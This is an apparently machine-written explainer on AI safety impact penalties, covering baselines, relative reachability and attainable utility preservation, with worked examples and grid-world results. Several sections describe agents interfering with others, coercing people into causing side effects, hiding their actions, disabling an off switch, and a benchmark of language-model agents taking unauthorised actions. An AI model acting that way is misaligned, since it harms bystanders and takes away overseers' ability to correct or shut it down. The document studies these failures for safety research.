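# Impact measures for limiting the side effects of AI systems: displacement and path-based penalties

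## What an impact penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an AI agent changes its surroundings. Designers can scale that number and subtract it from the agent's training reward, and the subtracted term is called an impact penalty. The penalty is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent's task did not require, including ones nobody thought to forbid. AI safety researchers have worked on such penalties since about 2012, mostly in theory and in small simulated worlds.

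The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent whose objective is to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The reward depends only on speed, so the agent walks through the vase. It does this without malfunctioning, because going around would take slightly longer and the reward gives it no reason to do so.

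A companion example is making an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an omelette can't be made without breaking eggs, while the system can go around the vase. A useful penalty therefore has to allow the system to break the eggs but deter it from breaking the vase.

### Why a list of forbidden effects fails

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that subtracting points for breaking the vase works if the designer anticipated that harm. But the designer may not be able to anticipate every other harm, such as a robot shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to all the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

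This resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. To describe an action fully, a programmer has to state both what it changes and everything it leaves alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) draw the parallel in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* and write that designers usually watch the agent misbehave and patch the reward instead. Patching is tedious and catches only the effects that somebody foresaw or observed. If an agent told to remove a computer virus also deletes the user's files, the designer patches the reward after the files are already gone.

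*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is easier to write because the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, and an impact penalty is a coarse substitute for it.

A list of prohibited side effects also becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more powerful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers goals such as filtering the spam in one account or curing one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these goals roughly as intended, but a very powerful one could satisfy the first by shutting down the internet and the second by killing the patient along with her cancer cells. The designer can add "and don't kill anyone", but each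 increase in the system's power makes possible new outcomes that the designer must also rule out. *Low impact*, an Arbital page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a similar point that a blacklist of dangerous variables fails when the system gains the ability to affect something that is not on it.

Unrequested changes are also an everyday problem for agents built on language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a trap that could lead the agent to take an unauthorised action, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting an unintended recipient. Eleven leading models committed violations in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 38.8% of the runs with ambiguous requests. Models that completed the tasks about equally often differed in their violation rates by a factor of 4.7, so a high completion rate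 is weak evidence that an agent disturbs little else. The benchmark can count violations because it specifies what the agent is authorised to do in each task. Ordinary users do not write such rules, and a general measure of impact would be most useful where the rules are missing.

### The formula

Most work on impact penalties belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A *state* describes the environment at one moment, such as where a robot stands and whether a vase is whole. At each time step, the agent observes the state, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that selects the action, or sets the probability of each action, in every state. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away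 counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

Impact penalties usually also need a "do nothing" action, which programmers call a *noop*. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A simulated grid can include such an action, but Krakovna acknowledged in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that it is much less clear what doing nothing would be outside simulations.

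With these terms in place, the general form is short. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The *baseline* s′ₜ₊₁ is the state the designer compares with the actual one, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. The *deviation measure* d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, which is zero when they match. The scaling factor β sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation. Other papers use λ or μ instead of β.

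β works as a price. Suppose that walking through the vase earns the robot 1 point more than going round it, that an omelette earns 10 points, and that d charges 1 unit, once, for breaking either the vase or the eggs. At β = 3 the short cut loses the robot 2 points on balance, so it takes the detour. The omelette still brings in 7, so the eggs break. Any β between 1 and 10 gives the same behaviour. At 0.5 the vase breaks, and at 12 the robot leaves the eggs in their box.

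The deviation measure in this example does not distinguish eggs from vases. The agent breaks the eggs but not the vase only because leaving the eggs intact would lose it more task reward, so nobody has to explain to it that eggs are for breaking. But if the short cut saved 5 points instead of 1, the robot at β = 3 would accept the penalty and break the vase. The formula blocks changes that the agent can avoid with little loss of reward, and these only partly overlap with the changes that the task did not require.

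A fixed prohibition would stop an agent from accepting a large impact for a large reward, but it would also make the agent much less useful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable. It could not make an omelette for any reward, because breaking eggs is irreversible. Armstrong and Levinstein instead keep the penalty and cap the task reward, so that the agent cannot gain enough to offset the penalty for an enormous impact.

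### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher then at Oxford, made an early proposal in a forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012). He reasoned that when people face a superintelligent AI, its goals are the most important fact about their future. If the AI has reduced impact, knowing its goals should not matter much, and the world with it should look much like the world without it. Armstrong wanted to express that similarity as a number and asked readers for mathematical tools to define it. In his example, a paperclip-making AI gains nothing from making more than a thousand paperclips and is penalized for the difference its existence makes.

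The paper with Benjamin Levinstein, a manuscript dated 2015 that appeared online in 2017, developed this into the formula U = u − μR, where u is the AI's active goal and R is the penalty. Between those dates, Amodei and colleagues presented side effects to the wider machine-learning community as one of five practical research problems about accidents. They proposed an "impact regularizer", which would give the agent either a preference for less disruptive methods or a limited budget of impact. They also argued for treating the problem in general rather than robot by robot. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over the furniture, so a penalty that works for one might transfer to the other. Krakovna and colleagues later separated the baseline from the deviation measure and tested combinations of the two on trained agents.

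Researchers who proposed impact penalties had different aims. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) illustrates the difference with the surface temperature of Venus. Suppose it rises by one degree while an AI works on a cure for cancer. A designer worried about harmful side effects would readily accept that. A designer trying to contain a very powerful system should be alarmed, because only such a system could warm Venus, and should therefore give that variable more weight than almost anything on Earth. Both designers could use the same formula, but they would define d quite differently.

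### The hope of measuring impact without knowing human values

Penalising change looks easier than penalising harm, because what counts as harm depends on everything people care about. The hope, as described on Arbital, is that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. For example, a low-impact system with the task of painting all cars pink would paint them and stop. It would not use self-replicating nanomachines that kept replicating after the last car was painted, even if nobody had taught it what is wrong with them. Krakovna, on AXRP, called this minimalistic value alignment, meaning that the system may not do quite what people want but avoids catastrophe.

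Penalising change in general is reasonable only if change tends to be bad. Amodei and colleagues think it does, because the world may already reflect human preferences and a random disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a change can interfere with what people want to do after the task. Someone will probably want to use the same room again, and they won't be able to put flowers in a broken vase. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, breaking the vase would not matter.

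Low impact is hard to define in physical terms because every action, and every failure to act, rearranges particles, and the rearrangements spread and compound. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge, because people use "low impact" to mean the absence of *important* change, and physical size is a poor guide to importance. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) relay the case of an AI whose actions leave the Earth very slightly unbalanced, so that the planets' orbits deviate significantly within a billion years. Killing every human being would move a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

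Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a chemical plant controlled by an AI system. The system is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will favour a reaction that produces little waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only harmless oxygen, but more of it. Adjusting β, the weight on the penalty, does not help, because the penalty depends only on mass. A high value shuts the plant, and a lower one still risks the release of toxic waste.

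The chemical plant example seems to rule out the strong version of the hope, that an impact measure can work without any information about human values. Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that a measure both value-free and useful is probably impossible, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. She suggested instead bringing in human preferences through the features the measure tracks or the weights it gives them. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching a system human values outright, but thought a separate low-impact term might make the reward easier to interpret. A weaker hope is still reasonable, because specifying that toxicity matters is much less work for the plant's designer than listing every bad thing a chemical plant can do.

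### Four design decisions

To turn the formula into a working penalty, a designer must first decide what to compare the world with, such as the state in which the agent started, the state had it never acted, or the state had it skipped only its latest action. The designer must then choose how to measure change. Relative reachability counts how many states have become harder to reach, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. A crude measure can defeat the penalty's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a penalty based only on whether the agent can get back to its starting state penalises breaking an egg as much as setting the kitchen on fire. Finally, the designer must decide how to add up changes over the course of a task and how much change to allow.

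Lindner and colleagues organise the subject around the baseline, the deviation measure and the size of the penalty. Naiff and Goel replace the size of the penalty with the agent's model of the world, because an agent can limit only the effects it can predict. Neither list has a separate heading for how penalties are added up, although this can reverse the verdict on the same behaviour.

A penalty on *displacement* depends on how far the world ends up from the baseline, while a penalty on the *path* adds up the changes made at each step, even if later steps reverse them. For example, if a woman walks three kilometres from her house to a lake and then walks back, her displacement is zero, but her path is six kilometres long. *All's Well That Ends Well* proposes "distance-impact penalties" and proves that their size depends only on the agent's final impact. *RLVP* (2026) instead penalises destructive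 actions along the way and leaves the outcome to the reward.

When a robot moves a chair to mop under it, a displacement penalty gives it a reason to put the chair back. A path-based penalty also counts the return move, so the robot incurs a smaller penalty by leaving the chair in the middle of the room. Displacement works better in this case, but it does not count changes that are later reversed. If the robot props open a fire door for an hour and then shuts it, the displacement at the end is zero, as if the door had stayed shut.

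## Choosing the baseline: what the world is compared with

An impact penalty compares the world with a baseline, and the same behaviour can be penalised under one baseline but not another. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers on side effects use the baseline to measure how much an agent has changed the world, not how well it has performed. An agent could therefore match its baseline exactly without achieving anything.

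Researchers mostly choose among three baselines. The *starting state baseline*, s′ₜ = s₀, is the state in which the agent began, and it stays the same throughout the task. The *inaction baseline*, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The superscript in brackets is the step at which the imagined history branches off from the real one.

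Suppose a robot starts tidying an office at 9:00. At 9:10 a colleague finishes the milk, as she would have done anyway. At 9:20 the robot moves a chair, and at 9:25 a visitor trips over it and breaks a lamp. At 9:30 the robot wipes the whiteboard. The table shows which of these changes count toward the penalty for wiping the whiteboard.

| Change | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
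| Colleague finishes the milk | counted | not counted | not counted |
| Robot moves the chair | counted | counted | not counted (counted at 9:20) |
| Visitor trips and breaks the lamp | counted | counted | not counted |
| Robot wipes the whiteboard | counted | counted | counted |

With the starting state baseline, the penalty covers every change in the office, whatever caused it. The inaction baseline leaves out changes that would have happened without the robot, but still counts other people's reactions to what the robot did. The stepwise baseline also leaves out those reactions, along with the robot's earlier actions, which the penalty has already counted.

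*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced AUP, connects each baseline to an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting state baseline suits a world that somebody has already arranged well. The inaction baseline suits one in which processes already under way, such as a factory's production line, will bring about good results if left alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes, including people, keep readjusting to what the agent does. The paper rejects the starting state baseline because it can penalise an agent for the movement of a clock's hands. It chooses the stepwise baseline for AUP because this avoids penalising one action repeatedly and gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline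 for the same two reasons.

### Interference: the sushi experiment

An agent that is penalized for the effects of other people's actions has an incentive to prevent those actions. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world called Sushi to isolate this kind of interference. After each action the agent takes, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the sushi alone or knocks it off the belt by stepping into the dish's square.

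Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The starting-state baseline penalizes this as a large change, and the agent can avoid that part of the penalty by taking the sushi away before the customer eats it. Both inaction baselines remove this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in the imagined history too.

Krakovna and colleagues used the same set-up for all their experiments. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total reward that will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimates as the agent gains experience. Over the first 9,000 of 10,000 training episodes, the share of random, exploratory actions fell steadily from 100% to zero. For the last 1,000, the agent followed what it had learned. A perfect simulator supplied the outcomes of doing nothing. The researchers averaged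 the results over 20 random seeds and scored the agent with a performance function that it did not have access to, on which 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes.

Because the researchers tuned β against the hidden score, failures are more informative than successes. A penalty that scores 0 failed at every β they tried. A penalty that succeeds may still be harder to set up in the real world, where the designer has no hidden score to tune against.

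Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi. Both routes earned the same reward, and it usually took the harmless one. With an inaction or stepwise inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty. With the starting state baseline, it scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, because it removed the sushi from the belt.

Unreachability, a cruder deviation measure, passed even with the starting state baseline. It measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, and reaches its maximum of 1 when return is impossible. In Sushi the agent can never return to the starting state, so the penalty is 1 on both routes and the agent behaves as if there were no penalty. This result hardly counts in the measure's favour, because the same insensitivity makes it penalise a broken egg as heavily as a burning kitchen.

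Because the two routes are equally long, even a tiny penalty can decide between them, so the experiment shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues changed the layout so that the agent had to take a longer path to reach the sushi. They gave it a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which works like a penalty for destroying options. The agent made the detour and took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with an inaction baseline. When they estimated the bonus with a small neural network instead of calculating it exactly, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

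Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with agents that plan nine steps ahead using a perfect model. In their test, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can reach its goal without touching the pallet. AUP with a starting state baseline acted to stop the pallet, while AUP with either of the two inaction baselines let it pass.

### A formal test for interference

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also gives a definition that a designer can check. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty or bonus remains. The agent then has no legitimate reason to depart from its default behaviour, which the paper calls the baseline policy and writes π′. An incentive to interfere exists if some other policy π does better from the starting state:

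W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

Here W is the expected discounted total of the penalty or bonus alone.

The smallest example given by Krakovna and colleagues has two states. By default the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and can't go back, but the agent can hold it at x₀. Both states can still be reached from x₀, so an agent with a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable tends to hold the world there. With a discount factor of 0.99, this incentive disappears only if a future task that requires x₁ is at least a hundred times as likely as one that requires x₀. Adding a baseline removes the incentive, and they proved that it does so in every deterministic environment.

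The proof does not extend to environments that involve chance. Suppose a person walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. If the penalty compares the actual room with an average of what might have happened, the vase is intact in 90% of the outcomes that make up the baseline. When the person does stumble towards the vase, the agent can lower its penalty by blocking them. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under the same luck. A programmer can do this in a simulator by fixing the random seed, but they do not know how to do it outside one.

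Lindner and colleagues discuss chaotic environments, where any action may eventually change the weather. If impact is measured against a single imagined history, every action appears to have a large impact and, as in their chemical plant example, no value of β lets the agent work while reliably preventing real side effects. They favour comparing probabilities instead, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein, who give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Nobody could have predicted this effect, so the probability of each election result is about the same with or without the AI, and its impact counts as low.

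Fixing the seed and comparing probabilities both avoid comparing one actual outcome with an average. Comparing probabilities is more practical outside a simulator, but it can miss damage the agent causes. If the person would have broken the vase one time in ten, an agent that kept the person away and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged.

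### What counts as doing nothing

Two of the three baselines depend on a notion of inaction, which researchers have defined in different ways. Armstrong and Levinstein take inaction to mean that nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. The start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's impact is the difference between the world given that the signal gets through (X) and the world given that it does not (¬X). This comparison works even if a block is extremely unlikely, so the designers can still expect to use their AI.

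Under this definition, the baseline world may still contain an AI. Engineers who press the button and see nothing happen will probably press it again, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, so the baseline world would contain the same AI, started slightly later. In the discussion of his online post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Alexander Turner adds that the engineers may instead decide that the design doesn't work and build a different AI. A designer who wants a baseline without any AI has to imagine that people abandon the project, which no one expects them to do.

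The experiments described above avoid this problem by using a no-op at every step, so the agent is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from never deploying the agent, because an agent can influence its environment just by being there. For example, a robot standing idle in a corridor still blocks it, but the no-op baseline includes the same obstruction, so the robot isn't penalized for it.

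A no-op baseline fails more seriously when an agent controls something that is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any point, the car leaves the road and crashes. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the stepwise baseline compares the stained seat with a crashed car, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill. They suggest using "follow the road" as the default instead, but find it hard to define such a default independently of the task.

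A baseline of inaction from the start would help in this example if the car was parked when the agent took control, because the car would still be parked in the baseline and the coffee would still be in its cup. It would not help if the agent took over from a human driver at speed, a case Lindner and colleagues raise. They conclude that the baseline should represent a safe policy, and that designing one for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem. Experts can write such a policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

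In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues see the baseline's purpose differently. For them, it represents what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. They argue that the agent did not cause a bad default outcome, and that the baseline is there to filter out such outcomes. This is persuasive when the danger exists independently of the agent, as with a fire it had no part in starting. It is much less persuasive for the car, because the crash is the default only while the agent is driving. A designer needs a safe default when the danger comes from the agent ceasing to act.

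Software agents may be an easier case, because many of their actions have an obvious harmless substitute. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a kind of insurance that prices each action before the agent carries it out. The price is the estimated risk of the action minus the risk of a "safe default", which Chen defines as the least committing action that preserves the same intent. For example, the agent would save a draft instead of sending an email, draft a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, or log a proposed change instead of deleting a database table. This is a stepwise baseline, since each action has its own comparison, but it uses a better alternative than a no-op.

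Chen requires the contract to fix these defaults in advance. Otherwise the operator could pick whichever default gave the lowest price, for example by comparing a risky payment with an even riskier one. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper. Writing the list of defaults also brings back some of the manual work that impact penalties were meant to save. But this list should be shorter than a list of forbidden effects, because an agent has far fewer kinds of action than there are things that can go wrong in the world.

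Another possible default is to hand decisions over to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by Kosoy (2021) for agents that can delegate any decision to a human. The reference is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. Kosoy's reference measures performance, but an impact penalty could use the same default wherever a competent person is available.

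### Blame for other people's reactions

A better definition of inaction does not solve the problem of the broken lamp in the office, which the visitor broke only because the robot had moved the chair. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it prevents other people's effects on the world as well as its own. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* he describes a machine that pushes a vase to the left and a person who then decides to break it. The person could not have broken the vase without the push. A penalty that uses the inaction baseline therefore counts the breakage as the machine's effect, which gives the machine a reason to guard the vase or restrain the person.

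A commenter on the post doubted that this would lead a machine to hold people in stasis, since that would itself be a large effect, and suggested that the machine might instead avoid undue influence on people. This seems right about crude restraint, because people in the baseline go about their day and locking them up would be a big departure from that. But the machine would still benefit from making people behave as if it had never been there, which it could do by hiding what it has done.

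Turner compares acting with not acting at each time step. The penalty covers only effects that appear when the machine acts and that also occur once it has carried out its whole plan. Because of the second condition, a machine that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is not penalized. The number of simulations grows with the number of time steps but not with the number of people. Turner concludes that this version counts only the machine's effects, not the person's, so the machine has no reason to prevent the person's effects.

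It does, however, have a reason to get people to cause its side effects for it, which researchers call *scapegoating*. A machine could threaten someone into breaking the vase and receive no penalty. Turner asks how to distinguish, without relying on human values, between a machine that forces a person at gunpoint to break a vase and one that does something after which a person decides to break it. He found no answer, and became more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

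Inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow if the agent stopped after its current action, reduce the problem. If the agent can foresee that a push or a threat will lead to a broken vase, the penalty counts the breakage at the time of that action. The agent then gains nothing by restraining the person afterwards. It may still benefit from limiting in advance how people can respond, and the penalty misses any reaction that the rollout fails to predict.

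### A procedure for choosing

A designer can first check whether anything in the environment changes without the agent. If nothing does, as in a locked and empty storeroom, the starting state and inaction baselines are identical. The designer can then record the starting state instead of predicting what would happen without the agent.

If natural processes or other people change the environment, the starting state baseline gives the agent an incentive to interfere, so the choice is between the inaction and stepwise baselines. The inaction baseline requires more prediction because, at step 500, it needs an estimate of 500 steps of a history that never happened. The stepwise baseline branches off only one step back, though it needs rollouts to catch delayed effects. If people also react to the agent, the choice depends on which failure would be worse. For a simple robot working among staff,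 clinginess is probably the greater nuisance, which favours the stepwise baseline. The inaction baseline is safer for a system that can manipulate people, because scapegoating is then the more dangerous failure, even though this baseline can encourage offsetting. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues switched from the stepwise baseline to inaction from the start because they found that the stepwise version misses some delayed effects even with rollouts.

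Finally, the designer should check what would happen if the agent stopped at an arbitrary moment. A no-op is good enough for a cleaning robot, because the floor just stays dirty. A driving system can't safely stop steering, so the designer should replace the no-op with a default such as following the road, and choose that default before the agent starts to act.

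## Choosing what counts as change: distance, reachability and attainable goals

After choosing a baseline, a designer chooses the deviation measure d. The simplest measures compare the actual state directly with the baseline state. More sophisticated ones compare what could still happen from each state.

### Distance between features

The most obvious approach is to list features of the world, such as the temperature of a room or the number of broken vases in it, and add up the differences:

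d(s, s′) = Σᵢ wᵢ · |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|

Here φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and wᵢ is the weight the designer gives to that feature. The penalty on the mass of waste in the chemical plant example is a measure of this kind with a single feature. The choice of weights matters because, if they are all equal, the penalty for letting a room cool by three degrees is three times the penalty for breaking a vase.

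Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid choosing the right features by using an enormous number of them. They suggest millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination v of their values:

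penalty = maxᵥ |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

As before, X means that the AI is switched on and ¬X means that it is not. Most of these variables matter little in themselves, but an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. The variables needn't be well defined. For example, the stock exchange figures could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. But the designer must leave out variables tied directly to the AI, such as its electricity consumption.

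This measure is meant for containing a very powerful system, and a robot could break every vase in a house without affecting the measure. The formula also gives almost no penalty to an AI that changes everything in unpredictable ways. With so many variables, each combination of values has a tiny probability, so the largest difference is tiny too unless the AI makes some particular combination likely. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and a sum over all combinations would at least remove this loophole.

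### Unreachability and the Box environment

Feature weights become less important if the measure depends on whether a change can be undone. A robot can warm a room up again, but it can't mend a vase. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1 the number of steps makes no difference, and R is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is then

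d_UR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

The undiscounted reachability penalty applies only to irreversible changes. The discounted form adds a small penalty for changes that would take time to reverse.

In both forms, any irreversible change receives the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible step, the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose the least damaging one.

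Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid world called Box, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so neither path allows an exact return to the starting state, and unreachability is 1 on both.

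The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move, so it takes the short path when the penalties are equal. An agent with the unreachability penalty scored 0 on the hidden performance function under all three baselines, the same as an agent with no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to the maximum of 1 under every baseline. The failure therefore comes from the deviation measure, and a better baseline can't fix it.

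### Relative reachability

Relative reachability considers every state the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline state:

d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is its size. For each state s, the formula measures how much harder s is to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages these losses. In Box, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. Pushing it to the right rules out fewer states, so the penalty is lower and the agent takes the longer path.

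Suppose a room contains three vases, and the agent can break them but not mend them. If nothing else in the room matters, there are eight states, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, breaking two leaves two, and breaking all three leaves one. With γᵣ = 1 and a baseline in which all the vases are whole, the measures compare as follows.

| Vases broken | Feature distance | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
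| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 |

The relative reachability penalty rises with each broken vase, but by less each time, because each breakage halves the number of combinations of broken and intact vases that are still possible. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would account for half of the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking all hundred would be less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

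Unequal weights on the states could correct this. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding them for a different reason, that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and propose learning the weights from human feedback. They also point out that the measure ignores the reward an agent would lose in reaching a state, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would lose a large amount of reward.

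A simpler approach is to measure only how much control the agent has over its surroundings, which researchers call *empowerment*. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state, so it is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different states. A penalty on lost empowerment would miss substitutions, because empowerment can stay the same when the agent loses access to a valuable state and gains access to another. Relative reachability counts the lost state and gives no credit for the new one.

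The main practical obstacle is that the exact measure requires computing the reachability of every state from every other state, which Krakovna and colleagues could do only in grid worlds. They suggest using a smaller set of representative states, but this requires a way to choose them.

### Attainable utility

Attainable utility, the measure behind AUP, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Each goal is a reward function r, and V_r(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal starting from state s. The measure averages the changes over a set G of goals:

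d_AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|G|) · Σᵣ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed checking that switching the AI on barely changes the expected value of any of a large set of utility functions. Their measure depends on how well each goal is likely to turn out, whereas attainable utility depends on how well the agent could do if it pursued that goal. Similarly, how much money a person expects to have next year may differ from how much she could have if she tried to earn it.

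Relative reachability is closely related. Suppose the set contains one goal for each state, which pays 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. If the agent can't collect the reward twice by returning, the attainable value of each goal is the reachability of its state. Krakovna and colleagues write both measures in a common form, which they call a *value-difference measure*:

d_VD(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

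Here x ranges over states or goals, wₓ is a weight, and f determines whether the penalty covers only losses or gains as well.

An example from the early work on AUP shows how the penalty is calculated. An agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket and so paint the neighbouring square, or enter the closet, from which it can't return. Its task is to get the square painted, which is worth 1. The penalty is based on four goals, each worth 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 if it doesn't. The first four rows of the table show the highest score the agent could still get on each goal after each action.

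| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter closet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty (average change from doing nothing) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Penalty divided by 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

The 0.5 is a scaling unit that sets how much impact the agent may have. Painting gives the highest score, so the agent paints the square and then does nothing. It stays out of the closet because going in would rule out two goals and earn no reward. AUP adds up these penalties over successive steps.

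The outcome depends on which goals are in the set. If the designer had left out the two closet goals, painting would change one of the two remaining goals. Its penalty would be 1/2, or 1 after scaling, and its final score would be 0. The agent would have no reason to prefer painting to doing nothing, even though the room, the task and the scaling would be the same.

### Penalising losses or all changes

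Relative reachability, as first defined, penalises only losses, because the function f(d) = max(d, 0) sets every gain to zero. Attainable utility penalises gains too, because it uses the absolute value f(d) = |d|. A designer can combine either function with either measure. One reason to penalise gains is that an agent with more abilities is harder to control.

Whether a penalty counts all changes or only losses can affect whether an agent disables its off switch. Suppose an agent has three goals, each to stand in a different square, and a person is 95% likely to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will probably be unable to achieve any of them. If it disables the switch, it can achieve any one of them. A penalty on all changes is the average change, 0.95, or 1.9 with the scaling unit from the paint example. The 1.9 penalty exceeds the 1 point the agent could earn from its task, so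 the agent leaves the switch alone. A penalty on losses is 0, because disabling the switch doesn't reduce the agent's ability to achieve any of the goals.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables an off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under every version of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses, but not under any version that penalised all changes. With the starting state baseline, it did not disable the switch under any penalty, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

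The result depends on how the environment represents being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern does not hold in a similar grid world where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They did not test the stepwise baseline, because their method for computing inaction rollouts assumed an environment without chance events. Still, the arithmetic is a good reason to expect the same problem wherever being switched off takes away an agent's options.

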